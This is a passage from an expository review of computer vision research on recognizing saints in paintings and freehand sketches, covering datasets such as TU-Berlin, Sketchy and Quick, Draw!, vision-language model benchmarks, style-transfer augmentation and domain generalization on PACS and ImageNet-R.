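Art historians often want to know who or what a figure represents, which is the subject of iconography. Painters identified saints by conventional attributes, such as a lily or a jar of ointment. To identify a saint, a program must first recognize these objects and then connect them to their meanings.

Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked several models to choose which of ten Christian figures, including the Virgin Mary, an artwork showed. On ArtDL, a collection of religious paintings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 90.5% accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 88.2%. Neither was trained specifically for the task, but both beat an earlier ResNet-50 trained on ArtDL, which reached 84.4%. A small CLIP model scored only 16.2% when the figures were described to it only by name. Newer models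 have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

High accuracy on ArtDL didn't carry over to every collection. On 718 paintings from Wikidata, the best result was 64.9%, from a SigLIP model. The researchers also found 36 pairs of nearly identical images, mostly with one copy in ArtDL and the other in Wikidata. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both copies the same answer in only a third of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in about a quarter.

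Two different answers about the same painting can't both be right, so Gemini was right about at most two thirds of these images. Spinaci and colleagues suspect that the models are sensitive to image size. The lists of ten names may also have differed between the collections, which would explain some of the disagreement. Still, a model that recognized the saint from the attributes should not change its answer because of a different scan. The models may also have memorized some famous paintings from captioned copies on the web.

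*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) tests whether CLIP can find such attributes within a painting. Schneider used seven techniques that highlight the parts of an image that most affect how well it matches a text, such as "snake", and compared the highlighted area with a box drawn by a person. The best technique met a lenient requirement of 30% overlap for 52% of the boxes in ArtDL and 29% of those in IconArt, another set of religious paintings. The figures were 75% and 66% for large objects, but only 21% and 9% for small ones.

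Some of these misses may come from the highlighting techniques, which can be too coarse to pick out a small object that CLIP did use. Schneider also warns that readers can learn little about iconography from the overall scores. Beards, angels and nudity account for 59% of the boxes in IconArt, while lilies make up less than 1% of those in ArtDL. A model could get a respectable score by finding beards and faces while missing most of the objects that distinguish one saint from another.

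## How well do machines recognize freehand sketches?

Programs trained on labeled sketches have been about as accurate as people since 2015, at least on one widely used collection. Programs trained only on photographs do far worse. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are harder to compare because recent tests mostly involve tasks other than naming the sketch.

### How freehand sketches differ from other drawings

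A freehand sketch is a quick drawing, usually from memory and usually by someone who isn't an artist. It has few lines, and many of them are in the wrong place. An edge map, by contrast, has accurate lines but can include folds, shadows and background clutter that a person would leave out.

People also draw features the object doesn't have. *The Sketchy Database* (Sangkloy, Burnell and colleagues, 2016) mentions elephants with oversized ears, spiders with smiling mouths and people with stick-figure limbs. Other people usually understand these conventions, but a program trained only on photographs has had no chance to learn them.

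Sangkloy and colleagues examined whether accurate outlines could replace sketches in training. They trained one network on real sketches and another on object outlines from COCO, rendered in the same line style, then tested both on finding the photograph that a person had sketched. Across 13 categories, the sketch-trained network ranked the right photograph first 35% of the time, compared with 11% for the outline-trained network. A network's results on outlines or edge maps are therefore a poor guide to its performance on freehand sketches.

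Sketches made on a screen also have a stroke order. People tend to start with long strokes for the overall form and add shorter ones for the details, and they pause more between strokes as they go on.

### TU-Berlin

*How Do Humans Sketch Objects?* (Eitz, Hays and Alexa, 2012) describes a collection of 20,000 sketches, now usually called TU-Berlin. The 1,350 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, drew 80 sketches for each of 250 everyday categories. They saw only the category name. The median sketch took 86 seconds and had 13 strokes.

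People who were given only a word to draw from chose standard views. Sangkloy and colleagues found that 85% of the buses are drawn directly from the side, 80% of the calculators are upright and seen from the front, and none of the ducks are flying. The researchers think this is partly why programs can recognize the sketches fairly easily.

People named 73.1% of the sketches correctly. The classifier that Eitz and colleagues trained on them reached 56%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. It relied on the directions of lines in small patches, much like the bag-of-words methods that other researchers later tried on artworks.

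Some of the human errors have little to do with recognizing objects. TU-Berlin has separate categories for seagulls, pigeons, flying birds and standing birds. A seagull in the air belongs in two of them, so to be marked correct, people had to guess which word the artist had been given. Their accuracy averaged 24.8% on these four categories and was only 2.5% on seagulls.

### Sketch-a-Net and the claim to beat humans

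Yu, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans*, reported 74.9% accuracy on TU-Berlin, 1.8 points more than people. Their network differed from those designed for photographs in three main ways:

- **Larger filters:** the first layer looked at patches of 15 × 15 pixels, while some networks of the time used 3 × 3. In a photograph, texture can show whether a small round patch is an eye or a button. In a sketch, the network has to see what surrounds it.
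- **Stroke order:** the researchers divided each sketch into early, middle and late strokes. The network received six images at once, showing each part alone, the first two parts, the last two parts and the whole sketch.
- **Several levels of blur:** they trained five copies of the network on sketches with different amounts of blur, then combined the results.

A single copy of the network scored 72.2% without stroke order and 72.6% with it. Either the finished drawing already contains most of the useful information, or splitting the strokes into three parts records their order too crudely. Combining the five copies added another 2.3 points, without which the network would have fallen just short of the human score.

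The comparison also favored the network. Sketch-a-Net had trained on two thirds of the collection, or about 53 labeled sketches per category, so it could learn what people tend to draw when asked for a "seagull" rather than a "flying bird". The people it was compared with presumably had no such practice. On the four bird categories, it averaged 42.5% accuracy, 17.7 points higher than people. These 4 of the 250 categories account for about 0.3 points of its 1.8-point overall lead. The result shows that a program can learn this collection's labels slightly better than people can guess them, but not that it is better at working out what an unfamiliar kind of drawing depicts.

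Yu and colleagues argued that recognizing sketches requires specially designed networks, but ordinary networks soon outperformed theirs. The table combines results from Yu and colleagues with later ones from Sangkloy and colleagues.

| Method | Training | Accuracy on TU-Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier (2012) | Sketches | 56% |
| AlexNet | Sketches | 68.6% |
| People | – | 73.1% |
| Sketch-a-Net | Sketches | 74.9% |
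| AlexNet | ImageNet, then sketches | 77.3% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet, then sketches | 80.9% |

AlexNet gained almost nine points when it was trained on photographs before sketches. Some of this gain came from a larger training set, since Sangkloy and colleagues used 90% of the collection rather than two thirds. Still, a network evidently learns something from photographs that helps it recognize sketches, provided it is then trained on labeled sketches.

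### Sketchy, which pairs sketches with photographs

Sangkloy and colleagues wanted sketches of particular objects, so they showed people photographs. Each participant saw a photograph for two seconds, then one second of visual noise to disrupt any lingering image, and then drew the object from memory. Participants could look again as often as they liked, but each new look erased the drawing. The researchers asked them to copy the pose and leave out shading and background.

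The resulting database, Sketchy, has 75,471 sketches of 12,500 photographs in 125 categories. Its poses are more varied than TU-Berlin's, and its rabbits less often have exaggerated teeth and ears. But the researchers left out photographs that a novice would find too hard to draw, such as close-ups of a horse's eye. They also checked every sketch and marked 64,560 as correct, 6,249 as ambiguous and 918 as erroneous. They kept all the sketches in the database, so studies that use Sketchy may differ in which ones they include.

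Each sketch has a matching photograph, so researchers can test whether a network recognizes the particular object drawn as well as its category. Sangkloy and colleagues asked networks to find the exact photograph behind a sketch among 1,250 candidates, ten from each category. A network that recognized only the category would have a one-in-ten chance of picking correctly. Their best network ranked the right photograph first 37.1% of the time, while people found it 54% of the time. People searched photographs sorted by category, which made the task easier, but they still had to choose among similar objects, such as several rabbits.

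### Quick, Draw! and the network that shaped its own data

The largest collection comes from Quick, Draw!, the online game that also supplied DomainNet's quickdraw domain. A player has 20 seconds to draw a given object while a neural network guesses what it is, and the round ends early if the network is right. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Quick draw and have a neural net guess what it is* gives the example of a raccoon drawing that prompts the guesses "bird", "cat" and "skateboard". Deselaers and Walker (2018), in *Introducing the Kaggle “Quick, Draw!” Doodle Recognition Challenge*, report that players had made more than a billion drawings, of which Google released 50 million.

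The network affects what players draw. Deselaers and Walker describe several kinds of drawing in the data:

- Some are complete, because the network recognized them only after the player had finished.
- Some are fragments, because the network recognized them early. These can be nearly finished or show only a small part of the object.
- Some show the right object, but the network never recognized it. Players often responded by adding details, or by scribbling out the drawing and starting again.
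- Some show the wrong object. Several players asked for a seesaw drew a saw.

When a game ends a player's drawing as soon as a network guesses the object, an unfinished drawing of a cat may contain just enough detail for that network, which had already learned from many other drawings of cats. A person or a photo-trained classifier might need the lines the player never got to add. A time limit alone would also produce sparse drawings, but the stopping point wouldn't depend on a network's guess. In the game, the guess and the stopping point are so closely linked that *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) treats the time until recognition as the drawing time.

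Each record also includes whether the game's network recognized the drawing, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Quick, Draw!*. Keeping only the recognized drawings removes many bad ones, but it also removes drawings that a person would understand and the network didn't, and it guarantees that network a perfect score on the resulting test.

A network trained mostly on one way of drawing an object can fail to recognize others. Google's *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* describes more than 115,000 drawings of shoes, most of which resembled sneakers. The network learned to recognize only this style as a shoe, so a player who drew a high heel would probably have run out of time before the network recognized it. The players also aren't a balanced sample of the world. *Billions of Sketches* found that 41.3% of the drawings in its data came from the United States and 6.3%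 from Great Britain.

### Storing a drawing as pen movements

Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, turned the game's records of pen movements into a simple format that is still in use. Each point in a drawing becomes five numbers:

(Δx, Δy, p₁, p₂, p₃)

Each point in the sketch is described by five numbers. The first two give the horizontal and vertical distance from the previous point. Exactly one of the other three, p₁, p₂ and p₃, is 1. If it is p₁, the pen draws a line to the next point. If it is p₂, the pen lifts and moves to the next point without drawing. If it is p₃, the drawing is over.

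Here is a very crude lighthouse, with a pointed tower and one ray of light. Positive numbers mean right and up.

| Code | Position | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | Bottom left of the tower | Draw to the next point |
| (1, 6, 1, 0, 0) | Top of the tower | Draw to the next point |
| (1, −6, 0, 1, 0) | Bottom right of the tower | Lift the pen |
| (0, 6, 1, 0, 0) | Start of the ray | Draw to the next point |
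| (3, 1, 0, 1, 0) | End of the ray | Lift the pen |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | – | Stop |

The format keeps the order of the strokes but not their speed. If the artist had drawn the ray first, the picture would look the same but the list would be different.

Ha and Eck used the Quick, Draw! dataset to train a network called sketch-rnn to produce drawings rather than name them. When they gave a version trained on cats a drawing of a cat's face with three eyes, it redrew the face with two. It had evidently learned what drawings of cats usually contain.

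The same format suits a program that guesses what someone is drawing before the sketch is finished. *SketchMamba* (2026) presents a network that reads one pen movement at a time, updates its guess and predicts the next movement. An ordinary image classifier would have to process the whole picture again after every stroke.

Learning to draw can also help a network recognize new shapes. In *SketchEmbedNet*, Wang, Ren and Zemel (2021) trained a network to reproduce Quick, Draw! pictures stroke by stroke, without labels for what the pictures showed. Given one example of each of 20 handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, a simple classifier using the network's internal responses was 91.7% accurate, compared with 73.0% for a similar network that had learned to match pictures with their stroke sequences but not to draw them. This benefit is much larger than the one Sketch-a-Net got from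 stroke order, but the task was different. Handwritten characters are also already line drawings, so the result is weak evidence about whether the network could connect a sketched horse with a photographed one.

### Learning from sketches and learning from photographs

The high scores on TU-Berlin come from programs that trained on similar sketches, so they aren't evidence of abstraction. *SketchTransfer* (Lamb, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) compared training on sketches with training on photographs, using the same test drawings. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide in ten classes, and the sketches came from Quick, Draw!, rendered at the same size. Quick, Draw! has no deer, so the test covers the other nine classes, with 2,500 sketches of each.

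| Training | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 11% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 23.3% |
| Photographs, best training method | 38.7% |
| Photographs and unlabeled sketches, best method | 58.9% |
| Labeled sketches | 87.3% |

The last result shows that most of the drawings contain enough information to identify the object. With ordinary training on photographs, the network failed to recognize more than three quarters of the drawings.

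Instance normalization accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy from 23.3% to 38.7%, reaching 35.8% alone. It rescales a network's responses to each image separately, which reduces the effect of differences in contrast. The rest of the improvement came from training on blends of two photographs and from penalizing the network when tiny changes to an image altered its classification.

Training on 90,000 unlabeled sketches helped even more. Several techniques encouraged the network to respond similarly to sketches and photographs and to give similar sketches the same label. This could be useful when drawings are plentiful but unlabeled. But after this training the network was no longer new to sketches, so 38.7% is the better measure of what it could transfer from photographs.

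The photo-trained network did best on airplanes, trucks and ships. Unlabeled sketches improved the results for birds, cats, dogs, frogs and horses, though the network still confused dogs with cats and horses. Lamb and colleagues note that people often draw only an animal's face, so the shape of the ears may be the only clear difference between a dog and a cat. Photographs offer many other cues, so a network can learn to classify them without relying much on the ears.

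SketchTransfer probably understates how well a larger network trained on photographs could recognize sketches. CIFAR-10 is small, and its images are too coarse to show much detail. Some classes also match badly between the photographs and the sketches, where lions and tigers count as cats. But a larger network and sharper photographs may not be enough, since the ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet-D performed close to random guessing on quickdraw images.

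Some experiments combine training on photos with training on sketches. Yu and colleagues trained a new classifier on a photo-trained network's responses to labeled sketches, as Mukherjee and colleagues later did. With AlexNet, this method reached 67.1% accuracy on TU-Berlin, close to the 68.6% for an AlexNet trained entirely on sketches.

### Vision-language models

Two recent evaluations cover vision-language models and freehand sketches, but neither reports how often the strongest current models can name what a sketch shows.

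*O3SLM* (Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested whether models can use a sketch as a request. In the counting test, a model has to count how many of the sketched objects are in a photograph. The table shows the percentage of exact answers. The first four columns use photographs from PixMo-Count, most of which show one kind of object, and the last uses the more crowded photographs in COCO.

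| Model | Sketchy | Quick, Draw! | TU-Berlin | Generated sketches | COCO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 45.9 | 24.7 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 40.2 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.3 | 42.3 | 27.6 | 22.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33.3 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 17.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 32.7 | 36.6 | 32.7 | 19.3 | 12.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 39.2 | 26.8 | 34.4 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
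| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.5 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.2 | 18.0 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 21.6 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| O3SLM-7B | 41.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 48.6 | 31.3 |

O3SLM, the researchers' own model, started from LLaVA-1.5 and was trained on sketches that a program had generated from photographs, then also on sketches from Quick, Draw! and Sketchy. It was not trained on TU-Berlin, so its 50.6% there shows that it could handle a new collection of sketches, but doesn't show whether it could handle a new medium. On PixMo-Count, O3SLM-7B had a higher average than GPT-4o because it did better with sketches from TU-Berlin and with generated sketches like those in its training data. GPT-4o did better with sketches from Quick, Draw! and Sketchy.

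A model that gives the wrong count may still have recognized the sketch. It could have recognized a bird and then miscounted the birds, or misunderstood what the second image was for. DeepSeek-VL2 probably didn't follow the task at all on COCO, where it scored only 0.6% while a smaller version of the same model scored 6.1%. GPT-4o scored much higher with the hasty doodles from Quick, Draw! than with the more careful drawings from TU-Berlin, probably because the objects and photographs also differed.

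A test of locating objects gives better evidence that the sketches themselves are hard for models to interpret. LLaVA-1.5-13B was 13.4% accurate when the request named the object, but only 2.8% to 4.2% when a sketch replaced the name. The larger O3SLM scored 21.0% with words and 14.6% to 21.3% with sketches. Training on sketches apparently closed much of the gap, although it also trained the model to handle two images together. Gupta and colleagues didn't report this test for GPT-4o or Gemini.

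The results for the small open models don't show how well the strongest systems perform. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models in the comparison, were no longer the newest when it was published, and their successors may do much better.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, introduced CommonSketch, a set of 23,100 sketches in 300 classes. Twelve volunteers without art training drew them, with 60 to 80 seconds for each. The benchmark tests whether models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL can tell if a sketch shows particular parts, like a zebra's stripes or nostrils. This is a more detailed task than naming the object, but a model could answer some of the questions from general information about zebras, without relying much on the sketch.

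CommonSketch can't show how often GPT-4o recognizes freehand sketches, because GPT-4o helped select them. Park and colleagues had it caption every drawing. If the caption didn't contain the class name, they discarded the drawing and had a volunteer make another. The remaining sketches, like the recognized drawings in Quick, Draw!, are therefore ones that a particular model could already name.

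## Does training on restyled photographs explain the gains?

Training on altered photographs clearly helps classifiers recognize renditions, even without adding drawings or paintings to the training set. The reason is less clear, but most of the evidence suggests that the variety of the altered images matters more than whether they make a network rely on shape, which is a popular explanation.

### How to alter a photograph and keep its label

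Augmentation adds altered copies of photographs to a training set. Each copy keeps the label of the original, so the alteration has to leave the object recognizable.

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to repaint all of ImageNet, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. Their technique, AdaIN, first passes a photograph through a network whose responses form a stack of maps, each showing where one kind of pattern occurs. It then adjusts each map to have the same average and spread as the corresponding map for a painting. If X is a map with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new map is

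X′ = σₚ × (X − μ)/σ + μₚ,

where μₚ and σₚ come from the painting. A second network turns the new maps back into an image. The average and spread record how strong a pattern is but not where it occurs. This is why style transfer changes colors and textures but leaves outlines mostly in place. The researchers took styles from a collection of 79,434 paintings and repainted each photograph once.

Repainting makes small patches much less informative. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted photographs, its top-five accuracy was 10.0%. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

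AugMix alters images without using paintings, by randomly combining simple operations such as shifting an image, reducing the number of color levels or inverting the brightest areas.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, a method for distorting training photographs, together with ImageNet-R. They used two networks that normally output an image similar to the input, one for compressing images and one for increasing their resolution. They damaged these networks, for instance by setting some of the internal numbers to zero or reversing their signs, and then passed the photographs through them. The resulting images have strange colors and textures, but the objects remain recognizable. Each network produced one distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trained on both copies and the originals.

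Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, restyled each training image with the help of another one. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases hold most of the visible structure, so the researchers left them alone and blended the amplitudes of the two images:

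A_new = (1 − λ) × A(first image) + λ × A(second image).

For PACS, they chose λ at random between 0 and 1 each time.

### The results on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several kinds of augmentation on the same network. The table shows top-1 error.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Photographs of the same 200 classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
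| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

Speckle noise, which makes each pixel randomly brighter or darker, helped only slightly. AugMix alone reduced the error by 5.0 points and DeepAugment alone by 6.1. Together they reduced it by 10.7 points, almost the sum of the two, so they seem to correct largely different mistakes. The combination also helped a larger network, ResNeXt-101, whose error fell from 57.5% to 47.9%.

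These figures are out of date. By 2020, Taori and colleagues had already reported 57.8% accuracy for a model trained on ImageNet alone, using a more accurate type of network and a form of adversarial training called AdvProp. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) reports 40.6% for a ResNet-50 trained with a later recipe, RSB-A1. That is higher than the original ResNet-50's 36.1% but lower than the 46.8% with DeepAugment and AugMix. None of these results shows how accurate a newer network could be if trained on ImageNet alone.

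Augmentation also can't explain the largest gain Hendrycks and colleagues reported. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images, which include renditions, had an error rate of only 24.2%.

### Restyled training images on PACS

Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) tested style transfer on PACS in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further in the usual way on three of the four domains, replacing each image with a restyled version 10% of the time. The table shows the results when sketches were the test domain.

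| Augmentation | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 65.7% |
| Flips, crops and color changes | 71.9% |
| The same, plus styles from images in the same domain | 77.8% |
| The same, plus styles from a separate collection of paintings | 78.9% |
| The same, plus styles from the other training domains | 79.9% |

Simple flips, crops and color changes added 6 points, and using style transfer as well added slightly more than another 6. All these networks had also trained on real paintings and cartoons, so the results don't show what a network could transfer from photographs alone.

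Somavarapu and colleagues say their method's gain was largest on sketches, but they base this on a comparison with other published methods. With styles from the other training domains, their network beat the best of the earlier methods by 2.0 points on sketches, 1.7 on cartoons and 0.2 on photos, but fell 0.5 points short on art paintings. They report their own network's accuracy without style transfer only for sketches, so the effect of restyling alone on the other domains is unknown.

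Restyling more of the training images could lower accuracy. Accuracy on cartoons was 78.8% when the researchers restyled a tenth of the training images with paintings, and 72.1% when they restyled all of them.

### Do the gains carry over to other real images?

In late 2019, before ImageNet-R existed, Taori and colleagues circulated an early version of a paper that raised doubts about methods of this kind. They found that many training methods helped with artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, but few helped with new, unaltered photographs. They measured each model's effective robustness, its accuracy beyond what its score on ordinary photographs predicts, on both kinds of test. The correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on the repeated ImageNet test set was only 0.24.

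Hendrycks and colleagues replied that augmentation had reduced errors on ImageNet-R, which consists of real images. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that the methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced a ResNet-50's error on these photographs from 58.7% to 51.7%.

But their other experiments partly support the doubters. They trained networks to classify North American shops from photographs of the storefronts, then tested them on shops in France. Without augmentation, the error rate rose from 27.2% in North America to 56.7% in France. AugMix lowered the French error rate to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

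Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their analysis. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points, and the ResNeXt-101 trained the same way had 11.2 points. But neither model had any effective robustness on the repeated ImageNet test set or on ObjectNet.

The two teams' results are compatible. Augmentation changes colors and textures, which also differ between photographs and renditions. French storefronts differ from American ones in design, and posterizing or repainting a photograph does not reproduce that difference. Success on ImageNet-R is therefore good evidence that augmentation helps with changes in surface appearance, but weak evidence that it helps with other differences between training and test images.

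Adversarial training is harder to fit into this account. One network trained this way, with extra layers to suppress noise in its internal responses, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and beat the version without this training by 5.7 points. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did worse than the original. Taori and colleagues leave open why training against tiny changes to pixels should help with paintings and toys.

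### Shape, variety or resemblance?

Altered photographs could help by making a network rely on shape, by adding useful variety, or by resembling the test images. More than one explanation could be true, but each would lead to different results. If shape is the main reason, accuracy on renditions should rise along with shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. If variety is enough, many kinds of alteration should help, even those that don't raise shape bias much. If resemblance matters most, the styles closest to the test images should help most.

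Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks using simple image alterations and no paintings. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
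| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of the photograph. A crop that small can cut off most of an object and leave only its texture. Hermann and colleagues raised the minimum to 64%.

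Accuracy on sketches did not rise in step with shape bias. Color distortion alone added 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained by the last row, while shape bias was still low. ImageNet-Sketch is black and white, so the network may have benefited from relying less on color. The last three changes raised shape bias from 36.1% to 62.2% but accuracy on sketches by only 0.7 points. They also lowered accuracy on photographs by almost 5 points, so a benefit from shape could have offset a general loss of accuracy. Even so, shape bias is a poor predictor of how well a network recognizes sketches, as Gavrikov and Keuper also found in their comparison of 48 networks.

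Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tried to separate the effect of shape from the effect of variety. They used 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, ResNet-18. They trained some versions on edge maps, which keep an object's contours but remove its texture. They tested the networks on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including noise, blur and frost, and counted how often the networks classified by shape in 100 images whose shape and texture conflicted.

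| Images used in training, besides ordinary photographs | Answers matching the shape, out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves accuracy and that the stronger shape bias is mostly a byproduct. The network trained on edge maps followed shape more often than the one trained on repainted photographs, but it did slightly worse on corrupted photographs than a network trained without augmentation. The most accurate network followed shape in only 22 images. Restyling photographs with other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings.

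A network that copes with corrupted photographs may still fail to recognize drawings, however, because a photograph of a teapot covered in noise still has the teapot's shading and much of its color. The researchers also tested their networks on edge maps, which are closer to drawings. The network trained only on photographs got 18.5% right, and the one that also trained on repainted photographs got 48.6%, although it had never trained on an edge map. Repainting evidently helps with line drawings that have accurate contours. But it increases both variety and shape bias, so this result doesn't show which is responsible.

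The results on ImageNet-R give a better indication of how much resemblance matters. Style transfer's error rate was 0.4 points lower than AugMix's and 0.7 points higher than DeepAugment's. If resemblance mattered much, style transfer should have had an advantage over both, because ImageNet-R contains many paintings and only style transfer uses real paintings.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested Noise2Net, a version of DeepAugment that distorts photographs with an untrained network with random weights. Its error rate was 57.6%, slightly lower than the original DeepAugment's, even though an untrained network can't have learned any artistic style. Some alterations may still resemble art by accident, since reducing the number of colors in a photograph can produce flat areas like those in a poster or cartoon.

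Resemblance seems to matter more on PACS. When Somavarapu and colleagues took styles only from cartoons, accuracy on sketches was 79.6%, compared with 74.5% when they used only the art paintings in PACS and 74.0% when they used only photos. Cartoons have strong outlines and little texture, so they are the closest of the three to sketches. But restyling each image with another from its own domain produced about three quarters of the largest gain, so a network can benefit a good deal from new mixtures of styles already in its training set.

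Variety in the training images fits the ImageNet-R results best, although a style close to the test images can add to the benefit. Shape may still play a part, but probably by changing how a network uses what it has already learned. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and used repainted images to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal responses, leaving its pattern-detecting filters unchanged. The network then classified 130 of 400 conflicting images by shape, up from 63.

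Hermann and colleagues found further evidence that networks trained on photographs contain unused information about shape. They trained a simple classifier on a ResNet-50's internal responses to images with conflicting cues, and it identified the shape in 66.2% of new images. The ResNet-50's own answers matched the shape only 16.3% of the time. The comparison favors the simple classifier because it was trained on such images, but it could not have succeeded unless the network's responses contained information about shape.

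### Training on generated images

An image generator can supply new pictures instead of altered copies. Sariyildiz and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which produces images from written prompts, to make synthetic versions of ImageNet-100. ImageNet-100 contains about 127,000 photographs from 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each synthetic version and tested it on real images.

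| Training images | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 87.4% | 58.4% | 39.1% |
| Generated from the class name | 63.5% | 64.2% | 41.8% |
| Generated from the class name and a definition | 64.8% | 51.4% | 33.8% |
| The same, with 50 times as many images | 73.3% | 59.4% | 42.0% |

The scores are for the classes that each test shares with ImageNet-100, so they can't be compared with results on the full test sets. With the class name as the prompt, a classifier trained on generated images scored higher on both rendition tests than one trained on real photographs, even though it scored 24 points lower on photographs. This advantage disappeared when images were generated for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The best classifier trained on those images reached 26.3% on ImageNet-R and 16.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 36.2% and 24.1% for one trained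 on real photographs.

The advantage with 100 classes may come from drawings among the generated images. Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed that a class name alone sometimes produced art, such as illustrations of pirate ships, and that adding a definition made the pictures more natural. In the table, the definition raised accuracy on photographs by 1.3 points but lowered it by 12.8 points on ImageNet-R and by 8.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, as would be expected if the classifier had been learning from generated art. Variety may also have helped, since prompts that placed each object in many scenes led to 64.0% accuracy on ImageNet-R.

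Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that renditions are common in such collections, so the generator had probably learned from a very large number of them. A classifier trained on its output can benefit from those renditions even if it never trains on one directly. Removing the obvious drawings from the output wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the more realistic pictures could still reflect what the generator had learned from art. A cleaner experiment would use a generator trained only on photographs.

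## Do methods designed to generalize across styles beat ordinary training?

Some methods change how a network learns from its training images, rather than restyling the images, in the hope that it will pick up what several styles have in common. Most of these methods do about as well as ordinary training when both get the same network and the same amount of tuning. With CLIP, the best of them do much better than ordinary training, but on PACS they do only slightly better than CLIP without further training.

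### Leaving one style out

Researchers call the usual test leave-one-domain-out. On PACS, they train a network on photos, paintings and cartoons and test it on sketches. They then start again with each of the other styles as the test, and average the four accuracies. *CrossFlowDG* (2026) gives the score for N domains as

score = (1/N) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N),

where Rᵢ is the accuracy on domain i of a network trained on all the others. DomainNet has six domains, so it takes six networks.

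Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimization, pools the training styles and minimizes the average error, ignoring which style each image belongs to. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports that it scores 97.2% on photos, 84.7% on art paintings, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches, an average of 85.5%. Each style counts for a quarter of the average, so a four-point gain on sketches alone raises the average by only one point.

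A network tested on PACS sketches has already trained on cartoons, the most similar of the other styles. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) uses a harder version, with two styles for training and the other two for testing. With ordinary training, a network trained on paintings and sketches averaged 90.7% on cartoons and photos, but one trained on paintings and photos averaged only 72.3% on cartoons and sketches. The second split is closer to the problem of abstraction, because the training images have plenty of shading and texture and the test images have little.

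### Matching features across styles

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer turns the features into a class. One family of methods makes the features statistically similar in every style. CORAL does this by comparing the training styles in pairs and adding a penalty to the usual classification error. In simplified form, for two styles,

loss = classification error + λ × (‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²),

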